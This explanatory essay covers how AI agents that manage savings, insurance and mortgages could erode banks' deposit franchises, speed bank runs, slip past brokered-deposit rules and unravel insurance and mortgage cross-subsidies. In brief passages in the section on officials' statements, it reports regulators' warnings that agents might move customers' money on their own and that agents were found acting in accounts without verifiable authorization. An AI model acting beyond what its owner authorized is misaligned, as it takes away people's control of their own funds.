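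The revision still finds that apps make banks less stable. At a traditional bank, the franchise gains value as interest rates rise, at any plausible rate, and this offsets losses on long loans. At a digital bank, once rates are high enough, so many depositors leave that further rises reduce the value of both the loans and the franchise. That point comes at a policy rate of 7% if serving deposits costs 1.5% a year, and at 4.35% if the cost falls to 0.5%. Short-term rates passed the lower figure in 2023, when they went above 5%.

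Cheaper service makes the problem worse because part of the protection comes from the bank's running costs. Higher interest rates reduce the present value of future costs. A bank with small running costs gains little from this, so its franchise can be worth more than before and still be a poorer hedge.

### Who switches and who stays behind

Large US banks rarely compete for savers by raising the rate on ordinary accounts. In *Deposit Competition Beyond Rates*, Benetton, Hébert and McQuade (2026) studied about 2,200 mail campaigns that 11 of these banks ran between 2014 and 2023. The banks paid close to zero interest on most of the advertised accounts, but offered new customers a cash bonus. The median bonus was $300 for checking accounts and $200 for savings accounts. A bank roughly breaks even on such a bonus if the customer leaves as soon as the terms allow, usually after 90 days.

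Benetton and colleagues estimate that a typical retail deposit is worth more than half its balance to the bank, because the bank can avoid paying interest on it and the owner seldom leaves. A deposit from someone who is thinking of switching is worth only about 6% of its balance, because that person will probably switch again. Sign-up bonuses therefore attract the least valuable customers, a form of adverse selection. In the researchers' model, if all depositors rarely thought about switching, a new customer would get about $4,700 instead of $208.

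More than half is much higher than the $11.43 per $100 in the earlier example. Much of the gap probably comes from the kind of account. With the market rate still at 4%, Drechsler and colleagues' formula also gives $50 per $100 if the bank pays no interest, has no running costs and loses only 4% of its deposits a year.

If agents switched accounts whenever it paid, every customer would look like the 6% one. Banks would have little reason to pay larger bonuses, and might prefer to reward customers who agreed to leave their money in place.

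Savers without agents could gain or lose. As an example of a loss, suppose a bank has 100 savers with $1,000 each, the market rate is 4%, and running costs are zero. Eighty of the savers are alert and stay if the bank pays 3% but leave if it pays 1%. The other 20 are sleepy and stay at either rate. Paying 3% earns the bank $1,000 a year and paying 1% earns it $600, so it pays everyone 3%. Now suppose 60 of the alert savers leave for good, perhaps for a money market fund. Paying 3% to the remaining 40 savers earns the bank only $400, while paying 1% still earns it $600. The bank cuts its rate to 1%, and the 20 sleepy savers lose two percentage points of interest because other people left.

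The opposite happens if agents make savers who are still at the bank more alert. With 20 alert savers and 80 sleepy ones, the bank does best by paying 1%. If 60 of the sleepy savers get agents, it does best by paying 3%, which also benefits the 20 sleepy savers without agents. The effect therefore depends on whether agents mainly help people who already shop around to leave, or get other savers to start shopping around. US banks with less attentive depositors do pay lower rates. In the British survey for the Mills review, the people who saw no use for AI in managing money tended to be older and poorer, so it is a real worry that agents will mainly help people who already shop around.

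### What agents could cost banks

In October 2026, The Jerusalem Post's *AI agents threaten bank profits* reported a calculation by Reuters. Americans have about $3.8 trillion in savings accounts, which pay about 1.9% on average. If competition from agents forced banks to raise that rate to roughly 4%, they would pay about $79 billion more a year. The calculation applies the higher rate to every dollar, whether or not its owner has an agent.

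An average deposit rate of 4% is probably too high to last. If the market rate is also 4%, the beta is 1, and with running costs of 1.2%, $100 of deposits is worth about minus $8.60 under the formula. Banks would charge fees, cut services or stop seeking deposits. They could afford to pay 4% only if savings accounts were very cheap to run or market rates were higher.

Several other estimates come from McKinsey, which sells advice to banks and so has an interest in their taking the threat seriously. Bloomberg's *McKinsey Says Bank Profits Face Possible $170 Billion AI Hit* (2025) reports its estimate that banks worldwide could lose $170 billion in profits if they do not adapt. McKinsey's *Banking's AI angst* estimates that bank profits would then fall by an average of 9%, with profits from consumer deposits falling by 27% and those from credit cards by 34%. The $170 billion therefore covers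 more than losses on deposits that customers neglect to move.

According to McKinsey figures reported by Computer Weekly, $23 trillion of the world's $70 trillion in consumer deposits is in current accounts that pay no interest. Paying one percentage point of interest on that $23 trillion would cost banks $230 billion a year. That is more than McKinsey's whole estimate, so the estimate is consistent with a lot of the money staying where it is.

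McKinsey's *The end of inertia* suggests that European banks' interest margins could narrow by 0.3 to 0.5 percentage points if 10–20% of consumers let agents sweep their spare cash into better accounts. This is a large effect for so few people. If they held 10–20% of deposits, they would have to earn about 2.5 to 3 percentage points more interest on all their deposits. The estimate is more plausible if people with agents are richer than average, or if banks also raise rates for other customers.

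McKinsey assumes in its worldwide figures that banks do not respond. But PYMNTS's *Big Banks Won't Let Outside AI Agents Move Money* (2026) reported that the largest US banks have already responded by refusing to let outside agents move money.

### What savers would gain and borrowers might lose

In the Reuters scenario, the $79 billion goes to savers. Somebody with $10,000 in a savings account would get another $210 a year. *The Dynamics of Retail Deposit Balances* (Argyle, Iverson and colleagues, 2026) examined 12 million accounts at 154 US credit unions and found that 10% of depositors held 70% of the deposits. If savings accounts nationally are as unequal, about $55 billion of the gain would go to a tenth of savers. The paper also found that people keep large balances to have cash at hand, not for the interest, so an agent with sensible instructions would leave some of that money where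 it is.

Borrowers might have to cover part of the cost. US commercial banks had about $13.9 trillion of loans in July 2026. If banks charged the whole $79 billion to borrowers, the average loan rate would rise by 0.57 percentage points, which would add about $1,140 a year in interest on a $200,000 mortgage.

The true effect on loan rates is probably much smaller. A bank can always use its deposits to buy government bonds at the market rate, so it has no reason to lend for less just because its depositors accept 1%. On this argument, the profit from savers who leave their money in low-rate accounts goes mostly to shareholders, and borrowers would pay little more if those savers moved it.

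Long fixed-rate loans are more of a concern. In *Tokenized deposits could affect bank liquidity, maturity transformation*, Levy and Ramaswamy, economists at the Federal Reserve Bank of Dallas, treat a deposit with a beta of 0.44 as 44% debt whose rate follows the market and 56% fixed-rate debt. If the average deposit stays for five years, they calculate its effective duration, a measure of how much its value responds to interest rates, as 5 × 0.56, or 2.8 years. A bank can make fixed-rate loans of about that duration without betting on interest rates. Levy and Ramaswamy estimate that deposits support about 80% of the interest-rate risk that US banks take on.

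Levy and Ramaswamy write about tokenized deposits, which could move between banks almost instantly, and note that AI agents might move them without the owner doing anything. If deposits stayed for 10% less time, banks' capacity to hold long-term assets would shrink by the equivalent of $580 billion in ten-year bonds. For a 10% rise in the deposit beta, they put the reduction at $700 billion, assuming that deposits stay for four years. Their formula gives only about $250 billion if the beta rises by a tenth, from 0.30 to 0.33, and about $830 billion if it rises by ten percentage points, to 0.40, so the published $700 billion seems to refer to something closer to the larger rise.

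Banks could replace the deposits with long-term debt and keep lending as before, but Levy and Ramaswamy expect this to make credit more expensive. They also point to Brazil, where the free instant-payment system Pix has gained around 200 million active users since 2020. Banks whose customers used Pix heavily held more government bonds and other liquid assets and lent less, and a larger share of their loans went to riskier borrowers. Pix speeds up payments but does not search for better rates, so agents that did both might have a larger effect.

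Long fixed-rate loans could survive even if depositors started moving their money to earn higher rates. Pension funds and life insurers want long-term assets and could buy more of these loans from banks, though probably not several hundred billion dollars of them at short notice.

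## Bank runs when withdrawal takes seconds

If a bank loses savers over several years, it can shorten its loans, raise capital or shrink. In a bank run it has days at most to respond, because many depositors withdraw at once, each expecting the others to withdraw or the bank to fail. AI agents could make runs faster. They could also leave more banks vulnerable to runs by moving some customers' deposits elsewhere beforehand.

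### The classic run

In "Bank Runs, Deposit Insurance, and Liquidity" (1983), Douglas Diamond and Philip Dybvig explained how a run can destroy a sound bank. Depositors don't know when they will need their money, so the bank lets them withdraw it at any time. It puts most of the money into long-term projects, which pay well if completed but badly if ended early. A depositor who expects the others to wait does best by waiting too, but one who expects a rush does best by withdrawing first, so either expectation can be self-fulfilling.

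*Bank Runs and Failures*, a set of lecture notes, gives a simple framework for this. Take a bank with $20 in cash, $80 in good loans and $90 in deposits. Its assets exceed its deposits by $10, so it is solvent. If depositors ask for more than $20, the bank runs out of cash and goes into receivership, where its loans fetch, say, 20% less. The receiver then has $64 for depositors who are owed $70, and they lose about 9 cents on the dollar. In general, a run can bring down a solvent bank if

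(1 − ρ)V < D − C ≤ V

where V is what the loans will repay if the bank keeps them, ρ is the fraction of that value lost in receivership, D is deposits and C is cash. If the loans lose nothing in a quick sale, ρ is zero and no bank meets the condition. This is one reason why regulators make banks hold bonds that are easy to sell. Deposit insurance works differently, by giving people no reason to join the queue. In the United States, the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC) covers up to $250,000 per depositor at each bank.

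### A run on the deposit franchise

Drechsler and colleagues showed that a run can also bring down a bank that holds only bonds it can sell immediately at a fair price. Part of the bank's value is its deposit franchise, which disappears when depositors leave.

The table applies their model to a hypothetical bank with $100 of deposits. The bank has a deposit beta of 0.2, a run-off rate of 10%, and yearly costs of 1% on uninsured deposits and 1.5% on insured ones. Its bonds have fallen in value from $110 to $96 as the market rate has risen from 1.5% to 4%.

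| | Rate 1.5%, 80% uninsured | Rate 4%, 80% uninsured | Rate 4%, 40% uninsured |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bonds | $110.0 | $96.0 | $96.0 |
| Insured franchise | −$0.5 | $2.4 | $7.3 |
| Uninsured franchise | $1.4 | $12.6 | $6.3 |
| Bank's value if everyone stays | $10.9 | $11.0 | $9.6 |
| Bank's value if the uninsured leave | $9.5 | −$1.6 | $3.3 |

In the middle column, the bank is worth about as much as it was before rates rose, because the gain on its deposits has made up for the loss on its bonds. If the uninsured depositors withdraw their $80, the bank sells $80 of bonds without any discount and pays the depositors in full. It then has $16 of bonds against $20 of insured deposits, and the insured franchise, worth $2.4, does not cover the $4 shortfall, so the withdrawals have made the bank insolvent. An uninsured depositor who foresees this will want to leave before the others.

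For each dollar of deposits, the bank's value when a share λ of the uninsured depositors stays is

v(λ) = v(0) + λu[(1 − β)r − c]/(r + δ)

where u is the uninsured share of deposits and the fraction is the franchise formula from the previous section, using the beta and running cost of the uninsured deposits alone. If depositors run when the bank's value falls below zero, a self-fulfilling run is possible when v(0) < 0 ≤ v(1). The bank survives if they stay and fails if they go.

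High rates increase the danger because they shift a bank's value from its bonds, which keep their value when depositors leave, to its deposit franchise, which is lost. When a large share of deposits is uninsured, more of the franchise depends on depositors who have a reason to run. A low deposit beta means the bank earns more on those deposits, so it loses more if they are withdrawn. Citigroup also had many uninsured deposits, but it paid close to the market rate on them, so it had little franchise value to lose.

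Drechsler and colleagues applied the model to 714 US banks. The average bank's equity had been about 10% of its assets, and by February 2023 its loans and securities had lost 8.2% of their value. Without any deposit franchise, about a quarter of the banks would have been insolvent. With the insured part of the franchise included, nearly every large bank would have been worth at least 5% of its assets even if all its uninsured depositors had left. The three exceptions all failed that spring. Silicon Valley Bank would have been worth less than zero, and First Republic and Signature about 2% of their assets.

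This is a good match, although the researchers knew which banks had failed when they built the model. The model also explains First Republic and Signature only by allowing depositors to run from banks that are weak but still solvent.

Jiang and colleagues found that a third of US banks were at risk of a run, but they did not estimate the value of the deposit franchise, the profit banks make by paying depositors less than market rates. Drechsler and colleagues put the figure below 1%, mainly because they counted this profit on insured deposits. Their estimate depends on insured depositors staying put. If AI agents led those depositors to leave for better rates, the share of banks at risk would rise towards the higher estimate.

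### Silicon Valley Bank

Silicon Valley Bank's customers were largely technology start-ups, many of them funded by the same small group of venture capital firms. Almost all its deposits were uninsured, and it paid very little interest on them. On Wednesday 8 March 2023, after the stock market closed, the bank announced that it had sold $21 billion of securities at a loss of $1.8 billion and needed to raise capital. Venture capitalists told the companies they had funded to withdraw their money.

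According to California's banking regulator, Silicon Valley Bank's customers tried to withdraw $42 billion on Thursday, about a quarter of its deposits, and the bank was overdrawn by about $958 million at the close of business. The Federal Reserve's review of the failure found that the bank expected to lose another $100 billion on Friday. Regulators closed it that morning. The FDIC reported that Signature Bank also lost 20% of its deposits within hours that Friday.

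Washington Mutual, the largest US bank ever to fail, lost $16.7 billion over ten days in September 2008, roughly 9% of its deposits. Silicon Valley Bank lost $42 billion in one day. Assuming a ten-hour day, that is $4.2 billion an hour, so it lost as much in about four hours as Washington Mutual did in its whole run. But phones and apps do not explain all of the difference. Continental Illinois lost about 30% of its deposits in ten days in May 1984, long before mobile banking, because it relied on deposits from large institutions that already moved their money electronically.

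*Social Contagion and Bank Runs* (Ruano and Rajan, 2026) describes modern runs as faster and more networked than the queue in the classic theory. The best evidence on who ran in 2023 comes from *Tracing Bank Runs in Real Time* (2024), in which the Federal Reserve economists Cipriani, Eisenbach and Kovner traced payments between banks and found runs at 22 banks, far more than failed. Large depositors seem to have driven these runs. The banks that had runs tended to be weak, but many equally weak banks had none, and banks with publicly traded shares were overrepresented. This suggests depositors were also responding to a signal that others could see. The banks that survived did so mainly by borrowing and raising deposit rates.

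The depositors who ran were mostly large customers with a lot to lose, not the sleepy savers of the previous section. At Silicon Valley Bank, they also had investors who told them when to withdraw their money. AI agents could give similar advice to a dentist's practice with $600,000 in the bank.

### How agents could start or speed a run

Drechsler and colleagues note that uninsured depositors differ in how closely they follow their bank. A run can therefore spread like a Granovetter cascade, from the most attentive depositors to the rest. Inattentive depositors slow the run and may stop it. Software that reads every filing and monitors the share price all day would make depositors at other banks more attentive, like those of Silicon Valley Bank.

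Agents also make it worthwhile to leave a bank at a lower risk of failure. Suppose a firm has $1 million above the insurance limit and would lose 10% of that, or $100,000, if its bank failed. If moving its payroll and regular payments costs $500 in staff time, the firm should leave when the chance of failure exceeds 1 in 200. If an agent does the work for $10, the firm should leave when the chance exceeds 1 in 10,000. The second threshold is so low that a thinly sourced rumour might be enough to justify leaving.

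Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman from Illinois, described to Banking Dive a world in which everybody's agent has standing instructions to withdraw at the first rumour of trouble. Those instructions remove the pause in which a person might wonder whether the rumour is true. If many of the agents share a model, they may also act in the same minute.

Simulations suggest that how software behaves in such a situation depends greatly on the kind of software. In May 2026, the European Central Bank described experiments in which algorithms that learn by trial and error coordinated well but were prone to extreme dynamics resembling a bank run. Large language models were less prone to these dynamics but harder to predict. *Ex Machina* (Anand, Kazinnik and colleagues, 2025) similarly found that language models understood the structure of the game but held differing beliefs about it, which weakened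 coordination. Most consumer agents use language models, so these findings are mildly reassuring. They are less reassuring if owners have told their agents to leave at the first sign of trouble, because agents with the same instruction would then withdraw together.

Some warnings about agents use the word "run" for withdrawals made to earn better rates, not out of fear that a bank will fail. *Is an Agentic Bank Run Coming?*, a note from the investment firm Apollo, describes assistants that move household cash from checking accounts paying 0.1% on average to accounts paying 3.3% to 5.0%. Such withdrawals can make a bank more vulnerable to a real run. The bank in the table's last column would still be worth $3.3 if its uninsured depositors left. But if half its insured depositors had already left for better rates, the value of its insured franchise would fall from $7.3 to $3.6, and losing the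 uninsured depositors would then make the bank insolvent, at −$0.4.

A central bank digital currency would give agents an extremely safe place to move withdrawn money. The IMF's *Containing Technology-Driven Bank Runs* (2024) warns that unlimited holdings of such a currency could make runs worse, so some central banks are considering a cap on how much each household or firm may hold.

### Deposit brokers that banks cannot see

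US law already has a category, deposit broker, for anyone in the business of placing customers' money with insured banks or helping to place it. Regulators worry about brokered deposits because the money moves quickly to banks with better rates, and because failing banks have used these deposits to raise money. Insured savers can accept a high rate from a reckless bank with little risk to themselves, because the FDIC's insurance fund bears the loss if the bank fails.

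The law deals with this by restricting the banks. A well-capitalized bank may accept brokered deposits freely, a somewhat weaker one needs the FDIC's permission, and the weakest may not take them. Banking regulators have no direct authority over the brokers. The system has worked fairly well because brokers usually place money through pooled accounts that the bank can recognize.

An agent that moves savings to the best rate does much the same job as a deposit broker, but the rules on brokered deposits may well not cover it. The definition of a broker excludes an agent whose primary purpose is something other than placing deposits, and a general assistant that also books restaurants and pays the phone bill has a good claim to that exception. Even if the exception did not apply, the bank might not know that an agent was moving the money. It would see an outside service requesting transfers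 from a customer's account, but not whether a person or a program had decided on them, or what instructions the program had. A weak bank could therefore take in hot money without knowing it, and a strong one could overestimate how long its deposits would stay.

The gap matters only if deposits of this sort are more likely to be withdrawn in a run. The FDIC's analysis of the runs on Silicon Valley Bank, Signature and First Republic has not settled whether they are. Graham (2026), in *The FDIC should release more data on deposit behavior during bank runs*, called the analysis informative but argued that it left unanswered important questions about regulators' assumptions on brokered deposits. There is even less evidence about agents, because no bank has yet gone through a run with many of them among its customers.

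Forbidding weak banks to accept connections from outside software would stop AI agents from withdrawing deposits within seconds, but it would also cut customers off from budgeting tools. A less drastic law would require agents to identify themselves to the bank. The bank would then know which deposits might be withdrawn quickly, though an agent's instructions can change overnight.

### What officials have said

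Foster told the heads of the main US banking regulators at a House hearing on 4 June 2026, "I don't think that we are prepared for an agentic AI bank run." According to Banking Dive, he said that with such agents Silicon Valley Bank could have failed in seconds. At a hearing in December 2025, the economist Simon Johnson also spoke of a run taking seconds and warned that reliance on a few large models could lead many depositors to act alike. Johnson's remarks are taken from Citizen Portal's *Lawmakers and experts warn agentic AI could accelerate bank runs* (2025), an AI-written summary, so the wording may be inexact.

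*5 dystopian AI futures bankers heard about at Jackson Hole* (Crosman, 2026) reports that Princeton economist Markus Brunnermeier urged bank regulators to get ahead of the risks from AI. In November, Federal Reserve governor Michael Barr warned that agents might notice that a bank is in difficulty and move customers' money out on their own, so the bank and its regulators would have to react faster. *Fed Warns AI Agents Could Speed Bank Runs* (EconoTimes, 2026) also reports Barr saying that major banks had found agents trying to act in retail accounts without verifiable authorization. This is evidence that people are already trying this, but not that a run has happened.

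As a remedy, Foster wants banks of every size to use software that shows regulators, in real time, which assets a bank could pledge as collateral to borrow through the discount window, the Federal Reserve's lending facility for banks. He argued that in a run that begins at 2 a.m. on a Sunday, the Fed cannot rely on a report that is three months old.

FDIC Chairman Travis Hill said Silicon Valley Bank's failure in 2023 showed that banks cannot always sell securities fast enough to cover withdrawals, according to *FDIC floats counting discount window borrowing toward liquidity* (Ni, 2026). He also acknowledged that banks still avoid borrowing from the discount window because it looks like a sign of weakness. AI agents watching for such signs could make banks more reluctant to use it. For banks that still fail, Hill wants resolution plans to give the FDIC rapid access to critical data instead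 of long narratives, according to *FDIC's Hill proposes fundamental resolution-planning reform* (Sanneh, 2026).

Faster lending is a good answer to the classic run, in which a sound bank needs cash but cannot sell its loans. It is only a partial answer to a run on the deposit franchise. The bank in the middle column of the table could borrow $80 and pay everyone who left, but it would owe the market rate on that $80 and would have lost its cheap funding. The loan would save it only if depositors were reassured and returned, or if the Fed lent on generous terms. More capital would absorb the loss. Drechsler and colleagues calculate that a bank whose deposits are half uninsured, with a beta of 0.5 on that half, would need equity of 20% of its assets to be safe at any interest rate, or 9% if rates never exceed 10%.

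### Why such a run may be unlikely

Most households have far less in the bank than the $250,000 deposit insurance limit. An agent has little reason to move fully insured money because of a rumour about the bank, and a well-designed one would take that into account. Insurance gives the bank as a whole less protection, since 39% of domestic deposits at the average bank in Drechsler and colleagues' sample were uninsured. Much of that money belongs to businesses, which also have more reason than households to pay for software that manages their cash.

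*AI agent bank runs possible but unlikely, experts say* (Crosman, 2026) reported in October that technical hurdles and depositors' inertia made agent-driven bank runs unlikely. This is persuasive if the run in question is Meta's Muse or another agent soon moving all consumers' deposits out of their banks. But a run on one bank requires far fewer depositors. At Silicon Valley Bank, a few venture capital firms and their clients were enough. And if inertia prevents agent-driven runs, it will do so only until people set up their agents.

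A more fundamental objection comes from Correia, Luck and Verner, who have studied US bank failures since 1863 and conclude that failing banks, with or without a run, were almost always weak already. According to *Bank Runs and Failures*, which summarizes their evidence, national banks that failed between 1863 and 1934 had falling profits and growing bad loans for years beforehand. Banks that lost more than 7.5% of their deposits just before failing looked almost the same as failed banks that did not. If runs often destroyed healthy banks, those with large outflows should have looked healthier.

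This evidence suggests that faster withdrawals would mostly hasten failures that were coming anyway. But weak banks don't always fail, and slow depositors may have given some of them time to recover. Silicon Valley Bank was weak, but so were many banks that survived 2023. The evidence also comes from a period when banks had less to lose if depositors left. According to the lecture notes, ordinary capital protects a bank even if depositors run, while the deposit franchise helps only if they stay. A larger franchise therefore keeps more weak banks alive only as long as depositors don't panic.

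### Earlier exits as discipline

Slow depositors can even keep an insolvent bank open. Suppose the bank with $20 in cash and $90 in deposits can no longer repay everyone because it made bad loans. If $75 of the deposits belong to people who never check on the bank, the other depositors can withdraw at most $15, so the bank has enough cash to stay open. It may go on losing money for years before anyone closes it.

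Before deposit insurance, the median failing bank lost 14% of its deposits before it closed. Since insurance was introduced, failing banks have typically lost about 2%, and supervisors usually decide to close them. AI agents could restore some of the earlier pressure from depositors. If uninsured depositors withdrew a little money after the first bad results and more after the next, managers would have a reason to raise capital while they still could. This requires agents to have different thresholds for withdrawing and to respond gradually. If they all waited for the same headline and then withdrew everything, managers would get no early warning.

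Agents working for insured savers might instead send money to whichever bank pays the most interest, which is often a bank that has trouble raising money elsewhere.

An agent could also avoid the problem by splitting a company's cash among several banks so that every account stays below the insurance limit. If enough customers did this, the uninsured share of deposits at the bank in the table might fall from 80% to 40%, and the bank could then survive even if all its remaining uninsured depositors left. The FDIC would carry more of the risk, and fewer depositors would have a reason to check whether their bank was sound.

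## Customers who do not switch: health insurance, mortgages and energy

The price one customer pays a home insurer or a mortgage lender depends on how alert the other customers are, even though these firms do not face a run when customers start paying attention. If customers who don't shop around have been helping to pay for somebody else's illness, cheaper loan or introductory discount, prices will change for everyone once they start.

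### Healthy people who keep an expensive plan

Handel (2013), in *Adverse Selection and Inertia in Health Insurance Markets*, studied a large American employer that changed its menu of health plans and made every employee choose again. In later years, employees who did nothing kept their existing plan, even though premiums had changed a good deal.

LSE's *Nudging people with better information may actually hurt health insurance markets* (2014), Handel's summary for general readers, shows the effect of the default by comparing two groups of about 1,500 new employees with almost identical demographics. One group joined in the year before premiums rose, and many of its members picked comprehensive cover, which then became their default. The other joined in the year of the rise. Both groups now faced the same prices, but the second was much less likely to choose comprehensive cover. Handel estimated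 that inertia cost the average employee $2,032 a year.

An invented example shows why helping these people choose better might not be a good thing. An employer has 60 healthy workers, who each need $3,000 of care a year, and 40 sick ones, who each need $9,000. All 100 are in a comprehensive plan that charges its average cost, $5,400, but they could switch to a free plan that covers nothing. A healthy worker values the security of full cover at $500 on top of the $3,000 of care, so the comprehensive plan is worth $3,500 to them and they would gain $1,900 by leaving it. They stay because they never get round to switching.

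Now software switches the 60 healthy workers out of the comprehensive plan. Each switch is sensible for the worker who makes it, and together they gain $114,000. Only the 40 sick workers remain in the plan, so its premium rises to $9,000 and they lose $144,000 in total. The whole group is $30,000 worse off, which is exactly the value of the security that the healthy workers gave up.

Handel found the same pattern with real employees. A policy that reduced inertia made people better off when the simulation held premiums fixed. But when premiums followed the costs of each plan's members, it made adverse selection much worse and lowered welfare overall, doubling the loss that adverse selection was already causing.

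This is probably the best evidence that friction can preserve something valuable. The inattentive savers in earlier sections mostly enriched their banks, whereas Handel's inattentive employees unknowingly helped colleagues who needed more care. But the evidence comes from a simulation of one employer's plans, and an employer could protect its sick workers in other ways, such as paying more of the comprehensive plan's premium itself.

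### When ending inertia lowers premiums

*Information Frictions and Adverse Selection* (Handel, Kolstad and Spinnewijn, 2015) describes two opposing effects of reducing friction in health insurance. People end up in plans that suit them better, which raises welfare. But their willingness to pay also becomes more closely tied to what they cost to insure, which makes the pool more likely to unravel. Using data from a large firm, Handel and colleagues found that the second effect outweighed the first and that the market for generous cover essentially unravelled.

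Handel and colleagues also found that risk adjustment, in which plans with healthy members pay plans with sick ones, greatly reduced the damage. In the invented example, the free plan would have to pay $2,400 for each healthy worker it attracted, and would need to charge a $2,400 premium to cover this. A healthy worker who left would then spend $5,400 in all, the same as before, and lose the security of full cover, so nobody would leave. In their study, the transfers had little effect unless friction was also falling, presumably because inertia was already keeping healthy people in the pool.

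The opposite result comes from California's exchange, where people without cover from an employer or the government buy their own under the Affordable Care Act. *Inertia, Market Power, and Adverse Selection in Health Insurance* (Saltzman, Swanson and Polsky, 2021) analyzes nearly ten million plan choices made there between 2014 and 2018. Almost 80% of people who renewed kept the same plan. The model can explain this only with a switching cost of $2,324 a year for the average customer, or 44% of the average premium. The researchers then set that cost to zero and let premiums adjust, first in the market as it was and then in three altered versions.

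| Market | Change in average premium | Change in welfare per person per year |
|---|---|---|
| As it was | −13.2% | +$902 |
| Insurers charge only their average cost | −0.9% | +$547 |
| No risk adjustment | −10.9% | +$658 |
| Neither market power nor risk adjustment | −2.9% | +$250 |

Four insurers dominate the exchange, and they can charge more because their customers rarely leave. Most of the fall in premiums comes from the loss of this pricing power, since ending inertia barely lowers premiums when insurers charge only what their members cost. Ending inertia worsened adverse selection in California too, but by less than it improved competition.

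So the effect of reducing customers' inertia depends on whether it was mainly sustaining a risk pool or a markup. That cannot be the whole explanation, because the last row of the table is still positive. Subsidies may account for some of the difference. Nearly 90% of the exchange's customers received subsidies linked to premiums, which protected them when prices rose and gave healthy people less reason to leave.

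Saltzman and colleagues assume that inertia distorts choices but doesn't reflect a real burden of switching, such as the trouble of changing doctors. They still find a gain from removing inertia if up to 80% of it does reflect such a burden. A more serious omission is that insurers in the model don't set low prices to win customers whom they can overcharge later. Banks face the same choice between investing in new customers and harvesting existing ones. If insurers use profits from inertia to fund cheap first-year premiums, ending inertia would help less than the table suggests.

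AI agents could sort people into plans by health risk more precisely than either study assumes. Most employees have only a rough idea of next year's medical bills, but an agent that can read their medical records might predict them fairly well. In a market with strong risk adjustment, better predictions would mostly help people find the right plan. Without strong risk adjustment, healthy people would leave generous plans sooner and in greater numbers than Handel's simulated employees did.

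### Who pays for a cheap mortgage

British mortgages usually start with a low rate that is fixed for a few years and then move to a higher "reset" rate unless the borrower refinances. Fisher, Gavazza and colleagues (2024), in *Refinancing cross-subsidies in the mortgage market*, examined £470 billion of these loans in the first half of 2015. Borrowers were paying the reset rate on 35% of the debt, and it averaged 0.52 percentage points more than the initial rate, adding about £855 million a year in interest. In the paper's model, the median borrower who did not refinance at a given opportunity would have saved £836 by refinancing, before counting the effort.

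If lenders had collected the same total interest by charging everyone a single rate, that rate would have been 0.18 percentage points above the discounted rate. Compared with that single rate, a borrower with the average discounted loan, about £141,000, was saving roughly £255 a year, and one with the average reset loan, about £113,000, was paying £380 a year more. Fisher and colleagues find that this cross-subsidy runs from poorer to richer households and regions.

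Richer borrowers refinance more because they have larger loans and so more to gain. They do so even though their estimated average cost of refinancing, including hassle and inattention as well as fees, is higher, rising from £1,896 for the lowest-income borrowers to £6,515 for the highest. Among the smallest twentieth of loans, 53% were on the discounted rate, compared with 81% among the largest twentieth. An agent that made refinancing almost effortless would remove much of this difference, because even a £200 saving would then be worth pursuing.

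Fisher and colleagues simulate a market with one rate for the life of the loan and no need to refinance. Poorer households pay lower rates and more of them buy homes. Richer households pay higher rates but are still better off, because they no longer have to refinance every few years. This gain for richer households depends on treating the estimated hassle of refinancing as a real burden. The average hassle cost across all borrowers is £4,042 but the median is only £456, so a small number of people with large loans and no apparent interest in saving money greatly raise the average. If some of them just forgot to refinance, the single rate would spare them less trouble than the simulation assumes.

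American borrowers, by contrast, typically have a rate fixed for thirty years but can refinance whenever market rates fall. Keys, Pope and Pope (2016) found that about 20% of those who would have saved money by refinancing, and had no obstacle such as poor credit, had not done so. The median borrower in this group was giving up about $160 a month.

This inertia is worth a lot to whoever owns the loan. Suppose new mortgages cost 5% and an investor pays $104 for a $100 loan that still charges 6%. If the borrower takes six years to refinance, the investor collects an extra $1 each year and makes a profit. If an agent refinances the loan next month, the investor gets back $100 plus a few cents of extra interest, and loses nearly all of the $4 premium. Investors can estimate how slowly a large pool of borrowers will react, and they pay accordingly.

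Berger, Milbradt and colleagues (2024), in *Refinancing Frictions, Mortgage Pricing and Redistribution*, estimate how the benefit is shared among borrowers. American lenders have limited ability to charge borrowers different rates based on how quickly they are likely to refinance. Everyone starts at the same rate, but over time the borrowers who refinance quickest pay about one percentage point less than the slowest. If lenders could tell them apart from the start, the quickest would pay 1.25 percentage points more than they do now.

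The subsidy also causes waste. Zhang (2023) finds that it leads active borrowers to refinance more often than they would if everyone paid for their own behavior. The excess is about 28% of all refinancing, and each extra refinancing takes staff time and incurs fees.

### If every mortgage refinanced itself

Berger and colleagues also modelled a mortgage that refinances automatically whenever rates fall. An AI agent told to take every worthwhile saving would do nearly the same for a borrower. Investors would lose the income they now get from borrowers who are slow to refinance, so they would demand initial rates about 1.1 percentage points higher on new mortgages.

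The slowest borrowers would still gain. Their average rate over the life of the loan would be 0.7 percentage points lower than it is now, compared with 1.2 points lower if starting rates had stayed the same. The quickest borrowers would lose, because they already refinance promptly and would start from a higher rate.

The higher starting rate also reduces how much first-time buyers can borrow. The monthly payment on a $300,000 thirty-year loan is $1,799 at 6% and $2,016 at 7.1%. A household that could afford only the lower payment would be able to borrow only about $268,000 at the higher rate, even though its rate would probably fall later. Berger and colleagues calculate that almost 20% of borrowers would have to choose a smaller home.

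Universal automatic refinancing is the extreme case. An Irish experiment found that reminder letters could substantially increase the number of borrowers who refinanced. If the whole American market responded in that way, starting mortgage rates would rise by about 0.3 percentage points. Refinancing has already increased by a similar amount among loans from online and other nonbank lenders, so some of this rise in rates may have happened before anyone had an AI agent. Agents would probably raise rates by between 0.3 and 1.1 points, depending on how many borrowers use them and how many would have refinanced anyway.

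Automatic refinancing might raise mortgage rates by less if lenders now keep some of what slow borrowers overpay. Berger and colleagues assume competitive investors, so the overpayment all reaches other borrowers through lower rates. Abel (2024) argues in *Equilibrium Mortgage Design with Heterogeneous Borrowers* that lenders profit from conventional mortgages. Borrowers who fail to refinance are also less likely to shop around for their first loan, and a conventional mortgage lets lenders charge them a higher effective price. A mortgage that refinanced automatically would remove that opportunity, which would explain why lenders do not offer one. The two accounts agree about who overpays but differ on how much of the overpayment lenders could give up before having to raise rates.

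Borrowers who are slow to refinance make new loans cheaper at first, but neither account suggests that they keep mortgage lending from collapsing. Without their inertia, loans would be more expensive and adjust faster. The danger is mainly in the transition, because investors bought existing mortgage bonds at prices that assumed borrowers would be slow. If agents spread quickly just as interest rates fell, those investors would take the loss before they could charge new borrowers more.

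Berger and colleagues tested a gentler way to reduce the subsidy, a contract that forbids refinancing for the first few years. It stops quick borrowers from refinancing repeatedly, which saves administrative costs and lets lenders offer lower starting rates. Slow borrowers pay substantially less on average, and quick ones pay slightly more.

### The price of loyalty to an insurer

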